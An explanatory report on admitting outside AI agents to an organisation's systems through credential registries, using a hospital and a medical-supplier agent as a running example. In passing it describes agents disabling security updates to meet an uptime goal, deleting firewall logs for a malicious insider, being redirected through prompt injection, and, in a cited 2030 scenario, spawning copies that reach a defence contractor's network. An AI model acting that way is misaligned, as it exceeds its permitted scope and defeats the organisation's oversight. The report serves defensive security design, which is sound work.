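# Checking outside AI agents against trusted credential registries before granting access

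## What an external agent is, and why admitting one is an unsolved problem

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person or an organisation, works out the steps and carries them out with little human supervision. Businesses use agents for customer service, security work and software development, and individuals use them to shop. Many of these jobs require access to somebody else's computer system, and the owner has to decide whether to let the agent in. One way to decide is a registry check, in which the agent presents a credential, a signed statement about the agent that others can check. The owner then consults a maintained record, the registry, to see whether the credential comes from a trustworthy body and is still in force. Hospitals do something similar by hand when they look up a new doctor in the medical register.

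Suppose a hospital uses software to track its stock of gloves, syringes and drugs. An AI agent sends a message over the internet asking for permission to read stock levels and book deliveries. According to its message, the agent works for a medical supplier. Granting access could help the hospital stay stocked, but the hospital did not build the agent and can see only the message.

### Agents and the people behind them

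*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) defines agents by their "capability for autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance that six national cyber agencies published in May 2026, describes how agents are usually built. An AI model, typically a large language model like those behind chatbots, interprets the situation and picks the next action. It is connected to tools that carry out the action, outside data sources, memory and planning components. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a task, so the program that contacts the hospital may not be the one the supplier started.

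An external agent is an AI agent run by someone other than the organisation whose system it is trying to use. The term is relative, so the supplier's agent is external to the hospital but internal to the supplier. The hospital is the relying organisation, the one that must decide whether to let the agent in.

Behind the agent stand an operator, who runs it and answers for it, and a principal, on whose behalf it acts. If the supplier runs the agent on its own servers for its own business, it is both. If it rents the agent from a software company that runs it and answers for it, the software company is the operator and the supplier is the principal, and the hospital has two parties to worry about. (Security engineers also use "principal" for anything that has its own identity in a system, and the Australian Signals Directorate applies the word to the agent itself.)

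The issuer checks the facts in a credential and signs it. For the supplier's agent, the issuer might be a trade association or a commercial certification firm. The registry is a maintained record of agents or issuers, their keys and their current status. A credential is roughly like a driving licence, and the registry is like the licensing office's files, which record a suspension even though the card itself looks the same.

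### Keys, signatures and certificates

Anyone can type "I am the supplier's agent" into a message. A credential is stronger evidence because it relies on a digital signature. The agent's operator generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key, then keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message, but producing a matching signature requires the private key.

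A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature schemes, shows the arithmetic. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, and the private key 7. To sign the message "4", the agent raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check the signature, the hospital raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message. If someone had changed the message to "5" on the way, the hospital would still have got 4 and would have known from the mismatch that something was wrong.

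The toy example is insecure because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11, and anyone who knows those factors can work out the private key. Real RSA keys commonly use a product more than 600 digits long, and no published method can factor a number that size in a useful time on existing computers. Real systems also reduce the message to a short fingerprint and sign the fingerprint. Many use different mathematics, but the two keys have the same roles.

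A valid signature shows that the signer held the private key, but not whose key it is. A fraudster can generate a key pair and use it to put a valid signature on the statement "I am the supplier's agent." A certificate links a key to its holder. The issuer of the certificate checks who holds the key and then signs, with its own private key, a statement that the matching public key belongs to the medical supplier's agent until 31 March. The hospital checks that signature with the issuer's public key, so it also needs to know that the issuer's key is genuine. Another issuer can vouch for the first, but the chain has to end in a key that the hospital already holds and has decided to trust. Web browsers come with a list of such keys for websites.

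Many agents carry something much weaker, an API key, which is a secret string that a program sends with each request to another program. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that such keys "do not prove identity", since any person or program that obtains one can use it. People leave API keys in configuration files and logs. An agent with a private key doesn't have to send the key itself, only signatures made with it. The hospital can therefore ask the supplier's agent for a fresh signature to show that it holds the key. This is called proof of possession, and the full check of the agent depends on it.

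### Four questions in one request

If the certificate is genuine and the signature matches, the hospital has established who is asking, which engineers call authentication. Opening the stock system on that basis alone would be a mistake.

The hospital decides what the agent is authorised to do. It might let the agent see stocks of gloves but not of morphine, or let it propose deliveries that a member of staff confirms. The general principle, least privilege, is to grant the minimum access that the task needs. This is harder with agents than with ordinary software. Booth and colleagues pose the open question of how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

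Another question is whom the agent acts for, and within what limits. The answer depends on delegation, which is a principal's limited and recorded grant of authority to an agent, or an agent's grant to another agent. The software company's agent may match its certificate, and the hospital may be happy for the supplier to book deliveries, but the supplier may never have told this agent to book any. People commonly give an agent their own password, which makes this question almost impossible to answer.

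The remaining question is whether the agent will behave well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches, and its owners have given it broad power to write and delete files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's identity is not in doubt, but its permissions allow both actions, so it does both and deletes the evidence. The agencies also warn of agents that reach a goal in a way nobody intended, such as one that maximises a system's running time by switching off security updates because they would require a restart. Similarly, a hospital's agent with a target of zero shortages could order far too many gloves.

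Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that parts of the internet standards community have worked on authentication, authorisation, delegation, accountability and privacy for decades. How to identify agents was still a recurring theme at IETF 127, a meeting in San Francisco of the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. It came up in two established working groups and in an exploratory session on how to trace what agents do under delegated authority. Flanagan asks why anyone wants to identify agents, and what that means for the people they act for. The hospital's reason for identifying an agent affects what it should look up. To bill someone when a delivery goes wrong, it needs the operator's legal name, but to block one malfunctioning program without cutting off the whole supplier, it needs a key that belongs to that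 program alone.

### Why the hospital's own directory does not help

The hospital can easily control access for its own agents. Like most large organisations, it keeps a directory, a database of the people and machines that may use its systems. When the IT department sets up an agent to reorder bandages, it creates an entry, issues a key, assigns a role and records which member of staff is responsible. It deletes the entry when the agent is no longer needed.

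Booth and colleagues list several existing tools for this, including SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across many systems. Fisher and Galluzzo report that enterprises and identity software vendors agree on the basic design, in which each agent gets its own identifier, credentials and permissions and is firmly linked to the user or system that operates it.

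The supplier's agent falls outside all of this. The supplier, or its software company, generated the keys, chose the model and decides who may give the agent instructions. It can change any of these without telling the hospital. Fisher and Galluzzo describe the extreme case, in which agents belong to individual consumers. Enterprises then have "little to no control" over the agent's identity and may struggle even to distinguish it from a human. A supplier with a contract and a phone number is easier to deal with than an anonymous shopper, but the hospital still sees only what the supplier chooses to show it.

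The hospital could give the supplier's agent a guest account, as it would a visiting contractor. This works reasonably well for one supplier, and it is probably what a sensible IT department would do now. But the hospital controls only the account, not whatever is using it, so it still has to take the supplier's word for what the agent is and who instructs it. Guest accounts also take more work as the number of hospitals and suppliers grows. If 50 hospitals each enrol the agents of the same 200 suppliers, that makes 10,000 separate enrolments, each with its own forms and chance of error. With one registry that all the hospitals accept, each supplier enrols once and each hospital connects once, for a total of 250. This reduction in work is the main attraction of a shared registry, but it means every hospital relies on checks that somebody else made.

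The same difficulty arises inside a single government. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the government does not yet have a unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity. One agency may therefore be unable to identify an agent that another has enrolled.

### The registry rule of the six cyber agencies

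The joint guidance of May 2026 contains the clearest official statement of what to do about agents that are not on the list. Its authors are the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, with two from the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners first recommend that every agent have a cryptographic identity with its own keys or certificates, and that both sides of every connection prove who they are. They then give a rule in several parts:

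- keep a trusted registry of agents
- bind each identity in it to the roles that the agent may perform
- periodically reconcile the registry with the set of agents actually running
- deny access to any agent or key that the registry does not contain.

The same guidance gives the reasons. Attackers steal keys that organisations leave unchanged for long periods, share among several agents or protect badly, and an attacker who uses a trusted agent's identity leaves records that look legitimate. Others publish malicious agents under names that resemble genuine ones. A list of keys is a good defence against these lookalikes, because a lookalike's name may differ from the real one by only a letter, but its key will not be on the list. The list is less useful against a stolen key, which stays on it until someone removes it. Reconciliation helps by finding entries for agents that nobody runs any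 more and agents that run without an entry.

This is sound advice for the hospital's own agents, but the third part is hard to apply to the supplier's agent. The hospital can compare its registry with the agents running on its own machines, but it cannot see the supplier's machines, so it cannot tell whether the listed agent is still in service or whether the supplier has started six more.

Under the fourth part, the hospital would refuse an unlisted agent until somebody adds it to the list, but the agencies' recommendations on identity do not explain how that happens. They set no test for an outsider to pass, and they do not specify who may apply, what evidence the applicant must bring, who examines it or how long a listing lasts. This may be because the agencies mark the passage as most relevant to developers of agents, who presumably know which agents they have made. Their advice on third-party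 components, the outside software that goes into an agent, has the same gap. They tell organisations to use trusted sources and keep a registry of components, which is adequate only for organisations that already know whom to trust.

So an organisation can follow the rule exactly and still have no way to admit an honest supplier. Whether it should turn away every unlisted agent in the meantime is debatable. The agencies lean towards caution. They write that immature standards make the risks of agents worse, and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

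### NIST's project, and what it leaves for later

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026. The NCCoE builds working examples of security systems from commercial products and publishes guides so that others can copy them. The paper proposes a project of this kind for the identity and authorisation of agents. Booth and colleagues also ask the public some basic questions: what information an agent's identity must include, whether that information should stay fixed or change with each task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys.

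The authors focus on uses inside an enterprise, where it is easier to see and control both the agents and the systems they enter. Their three candidate cases are agents that help staff with everyday work, agents that handle security information, and agents that write and deploy software. The challenge of managing "external agents from untrusted sources", they write, "will not be addressed under this initial effort". Later rounds could take up public-facing agents or those of individuals.

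Doing the tractable part first is reasonable for a laboratory project, but it leaves out most of the hospital's problem. None of the three candidate cases has an agent crossing from one organisation to another. The paper does not define "untrusted source", and one could argue that a supplier under contract is hardly one, but the hospital is still trying to find out whether the supplier deserves trust.

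The proposal attracted a great deal of interest. The programme entry for Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a conference talk on 10 November, puts the number of formal responses at over 600. The NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, announces that a summary of the comments is available on a new online resource hub, and that the centre now takes further comments on a rolling basis. (The page now has "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to have "AI". The project is the same.)

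Fisher and Galluzzo drew on those comments for their August post, which describes five bad habits: sharing credentials with agents, relying on long-lived keys, granting access too broadly, running agents under a user's local account, and asking humans to approve so many actions that they stop reading the requests. These are mostly mistakes by whoever deploys the agent, and the hospital cannot correct them at the supplier. But it can protect itself from some of them, for example by accepting only short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

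A separate NIST request for information, on the security of agents in general, drew similar replies. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds a consensus among the replies that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several companies asked for unique, checkable credentials for each agent and the ability to revoke them at machine speed. The web domain company GoDaddy proposed a naming service for agents based on internet domain names, which would at least give an outsider's agent a name that strangers could look up.

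NIST's most recent contribution is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy, published on 27 October as the second post in the series. NIST had promised in its August post that the next one would set out principles of identity and authorisation for agent systems that last. The demonstration was still only "planned" at the time of Galluzzo's talk two weeks later.

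## What a registry must record about an agent

A registry entry is useful only if the hospital and the supplier agree on what it describes. This is easy for a doctor, because an entry in the medical register refers to one person. But "the supplier's agent" could mean the AI model, the software built around the model, that software with a particular set of instructions, one running copy of it, or the company that runs it. The choice determines when an entry goes out of date and what else loses access when the hospital blocks it.

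### What one entry refers to

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) sorts some of these candidates by how long each lasts. A model stays the same until its developer retrains it. A configured agent adds tools and a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and it may exist for only one task. A running process is even shorter-lived. Two deployments of the same model have the same model-level identity, even if one books glove deliveries and the other writes poems.

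Four ordinary events show the differences: the model's developer replaces it overnight, someone at the supplier edits the system prompt, the supplier starts a thousand copies for a busy week, and the agent starts helper agents to do parts of its job.

| If the entry refers to | Model updated overnight | System prompt changed | A thousand copies | Helper agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model | new entry | no visible change | one entry, shared with every other user of the model | same entry if they use the same model |
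| the software package | no visible change if the model runs elsewhere | no visible change if the prompt sits outside the package | one entry | same entry only if they run the same package |
| the configuration | new entry if the configuration names the model version | new entry | one entry | new entry for each kind of helper |
| the running copy | same copy, possibly with new behaviour | same copy, possibly with new behaviour | a thousand entries | one more entry for each helper |
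| the operator | no visible change | no visible change | one entry | no visible change |

An entry that names only the operator remains valid after all four events, so a hospital that has approved a supplier has also approved whatever the supplier runs next week. If an entry names only the model, blocking it would also block thousands of unrelated businesses that use the same model.

One option is to record the software package's digest, a fingerprint that changes if any file in the package changes. But many agents send each request to a model on the model company's servers, and their packages contain little more than the model's address. The company can then replace the model without changing any of the supplier's files, so the digest stays the same.

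Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) say in *IDs for AI Systems* that when the underlying model changes, the system's identifier should change too. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare an agent that gradually acquires a new model, new instructions and new memories to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the crew replace one by one, and ask when the old agent ceases to exist. I doubt that a hospital needs to know this, but it does need to know which facts somebody has established about which version. If a laboratory tested the agent with version 4 of a model and it now runs on version 5, the test result is out of date but the supplier and the key are unchanged. So the registry can keep the entry after the update, provided that each fact in it carries a version and a date.

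The system prompt is harder to record. A registry can store a digest of the prompt, which keeps the supplier's instructions secret and still reveals any edit. But the digest doesn't show whether an edit matters. Adding today's date produces a new digest, and so does the much more important change from "propose deliveries" to "book deliveries". Somebody has to write a rule about which changes the operator must report, and a sensible rule would cover any edit that widens what the agent may do. Even then, the digest covers only the prompt. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an attacker can override a prompt through prompt injection, by planting instructions in material that the agent reads later.

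If a thousand copies of an agent share the same key and one of them starts booking the same delivery over and over, the hospital can see that a copy is misbehaving but has to block them all. Giving each copy its own key solves this, but then there are a thousand keys to keep track of.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering an agent's copies and helpers as a family tree. Each copy or helper gets its own entry before it first acts, listed under the agent that created it, and every entry traces back to one legal person. The operator decides in advance how many copies the agent may make and how many generations are allowed, because nobody could review copies as fast as software makes them. Blycha and colleagues concede that this does not stop anyone from copying a freely downloadable model onto hardware outside the scheme. It does limit what such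 a copy can obtain from organisations that check the registry.

I prefer a compromise in which each entry describes one operator's deployment of an agent for one job. The entry has dated fields for the model and prompt versions, and any copy or helper that contacts outsiders has its own key and a child entry. This takes more work than listing only operators, but it lets the hospital block one faulty program without dropping the supplier.

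### Registering an owner instead

Arbel and colleagues would avoid much of this by registering a legal entity that owns the agents' resources and acts through them. In their opening story, set in 2030, a man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

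The story contains two problems of identity. The first, called thin identity, is which human should answer for an action. The second, thick identity, is how to sort the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on whichever one misbehaved. The proposed solution to both is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued.

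A national registry would record that each A-corp exists, who owns it and which public keys belong to its management. The AI system in charge holds the matching private key and issues narrower permissions to others. It might let one copy inspect settings and another spend up to $100. The registry could also publish these limits, so that a hospital could see that an agent may commit its A-corp to at most $10,000, in one market, until a given date. The hospital would not have to decide whether it is dealing with the same agent as the day before. If the signature is valid and the action is within the limits, the action counts as the A-corp's, and the A-corp cannot claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

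This deals with thin identity directly, since every signed action can be traced to an owner. The argument about thick identity is more speculative. It holds that AI systems need money and computing power to achieve anything, so a system that controls an A-corp has reason to give broad powers only to others that share its goals. A-corps that choose badly waste their assets and disappear, and in time the survivors behave like single agents that respond to fines. The argument is ingenious, but it is a prediction about a market that does not exist. The paper's online simulation, in which language models adapt to changing legal penalties, supports the claim that models respond to incentives but falls far short of showing that groups of them would organise themselves into orderly companies.

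The objection I find most serious is the critics' fear, described in *Operational Agency* (2026), that developers and deployers could use an AI "person" as a liability shield to avoid blame for the harm their systems cause. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) adds that company law already struggles with the moral hazard of limited liability, the rule that owners can lose only what they put in, and that a similar shield for AI would make this worse. It also notes that electronic agents already conclude trades for humans without any new kind of legal person.

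Suppose the supplier puts its agent into an A-corp with £20,000 in the bank. The agent cancels a month of deliveries by mistake, and the hospital spends £300,000 on emergency stock. The hospital can immediately find out from the registry whom to sue, but it can recover only £20,000, leaving a loss of £280,000. If the supplier had made the same mistake under an ordinary contract, the hospital could have claimed against all of the supplier's assets.

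Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability anyway, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They reply that owners still risk their stake, and that courts can "pierce the veil" and reach an owner personally if the company had too little capital or served as a cover for fraud. Owners who order the wrongdoing, or negligently build a harmful system, are liable in their own right. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. The hospital has to win a lawsuit to benefit from these protections, so I would rather have the money set aside in advance. Blycha and colleagues describe such a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Its fullest tier of agent registration includes a surety bond, a sum pledged to cover claims.

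A hospital can adopt the useful part of the proposal, a public link from keys to an owner, without creating a new legal person, because the supplier is already a company.

### An ID for every running copy

Chan and colleagues wrote one of the early detailed accounts of what an agent's ID should contain. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which belongs to one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up both that aircraft's maintenance history and facts about every 747. An AI system's ID likewise has an identifier, which points to one running instance, and attributes, which are whatever others might need to know about it.

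The identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. An instance is roughly one chat session, with its user and its history. Instances need separate IDs because two sessions with the same model can behave quite differently, for example after an attacker hijacks one of them. When a deployer reloads a saved session, it would tentatively keep its old ID. When a session splits into two branches, each gets a new ID with a link to the original.

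Attributes can describe an instance's past behaviour, its properties, its context or its relationships to other instances. They can also be narrow or broad. An incident record might cover one instance, everything that one user has run, or all incidents involving hospitals and a particular dated version of a model. Our hospital would like to read something close to the last of these. For a first attempt, the paper suggests only three attributes: a system card (the developer's published description of the system and its tests), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of its ancestors and descendants.

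The family links let investigators trace a sub-agent back to the original agent and its user. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user sets an agent to make scam phone calls, and it starts sub-agents with several AI companies. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and investigators follow the links upwards from there. Without the links they would have to trace internet addresses, which would be slower but not impossible, according to the paper.

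Identifying every instance quickly becomes unwieldy. If the supplier's agent opens a new session every day for each of 50 hospitals, it uses 18,250 IDs in a year, nearly all for sessions in which nothing went wrong. Such IDs are reasonable for labelling log entries but poorly suited to a register that somebody examines. "IDs for AI Systems" recommends only limited experiments, and considers IDs most justified where AI systems can do a lot, such as making financial transactions or contacting people. Its scheme also relies on a company that runs the system for its users, and it leaves agents that people run for themselves to future work.

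According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), an agent ID needs at minimum a unique identifier for the instance, and could also include a system card or certifications. The paper also warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to single out particular agents and their users.

Chan and colleagues distinguish an ID's verifiability from its accuracy. An ID is verifiable if nobody altered it in transit, the claimed author wrote it, and it belongs to the instance that presents it. A verifiable ID can still be wrong because the author made a mistake or let it go out of date. They give the example of OpenAI, which by April 2024 had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, so a correctly signed link to that card would have led to a description of an older system.

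### What existing directories record

Several directories of agents and their tools already exist. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five designs. All were new and still changing, so the table gives their contents as of 2025.

| Design | What an entry recorded in 2025 | Who stood behind the entry |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | a versioned description of a tool server, without the code itself | the publisher, after proving control of a GitHub account and, for some names, a web domain |
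| A2A Agent Card | an agent's skills, capabilities, address and accepted login methods | whoever published the card, usually at a standard web address |
| AGNTCY directory | skills and subject areas; the models, tools and data the agent needs; costs and compliance conditions | the producer, by signature |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | an enterprise's agents, with controls on their lifecycle and access | the enterprise that manages the directory |
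| NANDA AgentFacts | facts about an agent, including capability claims with credentials attached | the issuers of those credentials |

The MCP Registry lists servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to outside tools. The hospital's stock system could appear in it, but the supplier's agent, which is trying to use that system, would not. The registry's method of checking publishers is still worth copying. To publish under a name based on its web domain, a company has to place a code in the domain's public records, which only someone who controls the domain can do. This shows that the company controls the domain, but it does not give the hospital the company's legal name or test whether the description is accurate.

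An Agent Card, from the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), describes an agent mainly for anyone who wants to call it. The agent's publisher writes the card, which lists the agent's skills and the logins it accepts. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that A2A used signatures to protect the integrity of cards but left decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols, and that MCP put identity outside its scope by design. A signed card is still the supplier's account of itself, and the signature means only that nobody has tampered with that account.

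AGNTCY's records are more sophisticated but have the same limit. Each record is named by its own digest, so altering a record in effect creates another one. A separate signature shows who produced the record and from which revision of the source. However, the digest doesn't show whether the record's statements are true. The record does list the models an agent depends on, which would help with the overnight update if the producer kept the record accurate.

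Entra Agent ID is closest to the hospital's own directory of staff and machines. Blycha and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still class it with the tools that enterprises use to govern identities. It could help the supplier manage its agents, but the hospital would then depend on how well the supplier managed them. NANDA's idea is the most promising of the five for dealing with strangers, because a different issuer can support each claim. For example, a testing laboratory could sign the test result and a trade association could sign the company's name. The hospital would still have to decide which issuers to trust.

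### A card with a ceiling on permissions

A more recent design puts the permissions into the credential itself. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose an Agent Identity Card with this formula:

card = Sign_registry(identifier ‖ public key ‖ maximum permissions)

The double bars mean that the items are joined end to end, and the registry signs the result. The identifier is a string of characters derived from the developer, the code package and the setting where the agent runs. The public key belongs to the agent. The last item lists everything the agent may ever do. If the supplier quietly added "cancel deliveries" to the list, the registry's signature would no longer match and the hospital's software would reject the card.

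The developer declares what an agent can do, and each later party can only remove actions from that list. Say the developer of the supplier's software declares that it can read stock, book deliveries, cancel deliveries and send invoices. The supplier chooses the first three, and the registry checks that they are a subset of the developer's list and signs them. When the agent arrives, the hospital allows it to read stock and book deliveries. The session permits only those two actions, because they are on both the signed list and the hospital's. If a hospital administrator ticked "send invoices" by mistake, the agent still could not send them, because that action is not on the signed list.

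Each helper agent gets its own key and a child card. Its permissions must be a subset of its parent agent's, and its card cannot outlast the parent's. For example, if the parent may read stock levels and book deliveries until 31 March, its helpers cannot cancel deliveries, and their access must end by that date.

Zou and colleagues want the card to establish four facts: who built the agent, what code it runs, who operates it and in what setting. The registry checks the developer's enrolment and the digest of the code, and records the setting. For the operator, it relies on a login through a service such as Google or GitHub. This seems to me the weakest of the four, because a Google login shows that somebody controls an account, but a hospital with a missing delivery needs a company's legal name. The formula also builds the identifier from only the other three facts, although the text describes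 the operator's login as bound to the card. The code digest is weak too because, as I described earlier, it can stay the same when a remotely hosted model changes.

*InterSAGE* is a design paper that leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later publications. Its security argument assumes that the registry is honest and that nobody has stolen its main key. Within those limits, the ceiling is a good idea because it turns a promise about permitted uses into a rule the hospital's software can enforce.

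The card is deliberately small, so addresses, supported protocols, version and a description go into a separate registration record, which the agent signs with its own key. That record can include labels such as "legal-review" to help others find an agent with the right expertise, but these labels grant no permissions. Skills and tools come with credentials signed by their suppliers, which keeps them separate from the operator's own claims about the agent.

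### The fields, and who can vouch for them

I derived eleven fields from these designs and the hospital's needs. The last column shows the widest audience that I think should see each one.

| Field | Who could vouch for it | How it could be false | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | the registry, which assigns it | one agent has two entries, or two agents share one | everyone |
| Public key | the issuer, after asking for a test signature | a thief has the private key, or several agents share it | everyone |
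| Operator | the issuer, from a company register | a shell company, or an impostor using a real company's papers | everyone, if it is a company |
| Accountable contact | the issuer, by ringing them | the person has left, or works only office hours | relying organisations |
| Model and version | the company that hosts the model | an update since the last check, or a cheaper substitute | relying organisations |
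| Permitted uses | the operator for the intention, the issuer for the approved ceiling | the software can do things that the list omits | everyone for the type of use, relying organisations for sums of money |
| Evaluations | the laboratory that ran the tests | the tests used an older version, or the operator submitted only the good ones | everyone for the result, relying organisations for the details |
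| Incidents | the organisation that suffered them, then the registry | nobody reported a failure, or a competitor invented one | everyone once confirmed, relying organisations before that |
| Issuer | a body that the hospital already trusts | an impostor's key, or a real issuer that skipped the checks | everyone |
| Expiry | the issuer, which sets the date | the facts change before the date arrives | everyone |
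| Status | the registry | a suspension that nobody has entered yet | everyone |

The operator can supply nearly all of this itself, and in a low-budget registry it will. The record therefore has to show, for each field, whether the operator declared it or an issuer checked it, and if an issuer checked it, how and when. A single signature over the whole record hides this difference. Suppose the supplier writes "tested for safe operation" in a box marked "description", and the trade association checks only the company's name and signs the form. A busy reader at the hospital sees the signature under the safety claim and is misled into thinking the association checked it, even though everyone has behaved more or less honestly.

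The model field will need the label "declared" most often. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model card, the model's equivalent of a system card, is a disclosure and gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in service is the one described. An issuer can ask the supplier which model it uses and check the invoice from the model company, but it can't easily see which model answered a given request. Until it has technical proof of that, it can honestly label the field only as "declared".

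A registry can record an evaluation as a checked fact if the testing laboratory signs its own report and the report identifies the version of the agent tested. However, a supplier can still commission five tests and file only the best result without submitting anything false. Registering each test before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, would help, but I have not seen an agent registry design that includes this.

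The incentives to report incidents accurately are worse. The operator would rather not report them, the hospital may not want to admit that an outside program left it without gloves, and a rival supplier might report some that never happened. An empty incident field might mean that the agent is reliable, that it is new, or that its customers don't report incidents. The registry should at least show how long the agent has been in service and how many organisations use it, because no incidents in three years at 40 hospitals is much better evidence than no incidents in a few days.

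Official schemes tend to require less. The EU's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register, and Blycha and colleagues observe that the resulting database records that a system exists and who provides it, but doesn't link the system's conduct to its entry. Werbach's standard tier, as they describe it, is closer to the list above: the agent's function, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may access and a grade for its autonomy. The autonomy grade would be useful to a hospital, but I would put it under permitted uses, where it can be a plain rule about which actions need a human's approval.

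The designs disagree about how much to publish. Blycha and colleagues want a "name-blind" public record, with no personal identities or commercial terms. Arbel and colleagues want changes of ownership publicly recorded, but they also compare their credential to a credit card, which a shop can accept without learning who the holder is. I am not sure one registry can do both. Chan and colleagues would show different attributes to different readers, with a user's identity perhaps available only to the authorities. For an agent that a company runs, I think the case for publishing the company's name is strong, since companies already appear in public registers. The case is weaker for an individual's shopping agent, because a public entry could expose its owner's habits. Public records could also reveal commercial secrets. If every hospital that admitted the supplier's agent added a public credential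 to the agent's record, competitors could identify the supplier's customers.

### A record for the supplier's agent

Here is a possible entry for the agent that contacted the hospital, with invented details. I assume that the supplier runs the agent and is therefore its operator. The entry has no field for the principal, who can change from one task to the next and should be recorded with the evidence of delegation.

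| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | MED-0417 | assigned by the registry |
| Public key | fingerprint beginning 9F3A | checked: the agent signed a fresh test message on 1 December 2026 |
| Operator | Example Medical Supplies Ltd | checked against the company register on 1 December 2026 |
| Accountable contact | head of logistics, with a 24-hour telephone number | checked: the issuer rang at 11 p.m. and somebody answered |
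| Model and version | a commercial language model, version 4; digest of the system prompt | declared by the operator |
| Permitted uses | read stock levels of gloves, syringes and dressings; book deliveries up to £5,000 each; one running copy; no helper agents in contact with hospitals | declared by the operator; the issuer checked that a director had approved the list, and did not test the software's limits |
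| Evaluations | 200 simulated bookings with model version 4, 3 of them wrong | checked: the laboratory signed the report in November 2026 |
| Incidents | one duplicate delivery at another hospital, October 2026; in service for 14 months at 12 hospitals | incident checked with the hospital concerned; length of service and number of hospitals declared |
| Issuer | a trade association of medical suppliers | for the hospital to check |
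| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | set by the issuer |
| Status | active at 9 a.m. on 5 December 2026 | set by the registry |

A stock manager could make a decent first decision from this information. The company is real, someone answers the phone at night, and the agent got 1.5% of its test bookings wrong. That error rate is tolerable for glove orders if staff check the larger ones. The agent has no business asking about morphine, so the hospital can refuse any such request outright.

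Suppose the model company moves its customers to version 5 in January. The identifier, key and operator stay the same. If the supplier reports the change, the hospital can see that the evaluation applies to version 4, and it might limit the agent to proposing deliveries until the laboratory repeats the test. If the supplier doesn't report the change, perhaps because the model company never announced it, the entry will still show version 4 and an error rate that may no longer be right.

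## How an agent's credential is checked, step by step

On the morning of 5 December 2026, agent MED-0417 asks the hospital for permission to read its glove stock levels and book a delivery worth £1,800. The hospital already buys from the supplier but has never dealt with this agent. The hospital's software reaches a decision in seven steps. The table lists each step, the fields it uses (taken from the sample registry entry where possible), and an attack that would work if the hospital skipped it.

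| Step | Fields | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the registry entry and key | agent: MED-0417; key: fingerprint 9F3A | an attacker uses a key that no registry has linked to the supplier |
| 2. Verify the issuer's signature | operator, key, permitted uses and expiry date; the trade association's signature over all of them | an attacker changes the booking limit from £5,000 to £500,000 |
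| 3. Test possession of the private key | the hospital's challenge; the agent's signed answer | an attacker gets in with a copy of the supplier's credential |
| 4. Check expiry and status | expires: 31 March 2027; status: active at 9 a.m. | a thief uses a stolen key for another 116 days after the supplier reports the theft |
| 5. Read the claimed authority | acts for: Example Medical Supplies Ltd; wants: read glove stock, book £1,800 delivery | a genuine agent does a job that the supplier never gave it |
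| 6. Apply the hospital's own policy | supplier under contract: yes; limit without staff approval: £2,000 | any company with a valid listing can book deliveries |
| 7. Issue an access token | for: the stock system; actions: as approved; expires: 9.20 a.m.; key: 9F3A | one morning's approval turns into a standing password |

Finding the key and testing who holds it are both harder than the table suggests.

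### Finding the right key

The hospital's settings list the registries it accepts, and its software should look for MED-0417 only in those. If the software instead followed a registry address in the message, an attacker could set up a registry with a favorable entry for a malicious agent, and every later signature would be valid. For the same reason, the hospital needs to get the public key of the issuer, the trade association, in advance and from somewhere other than the request.

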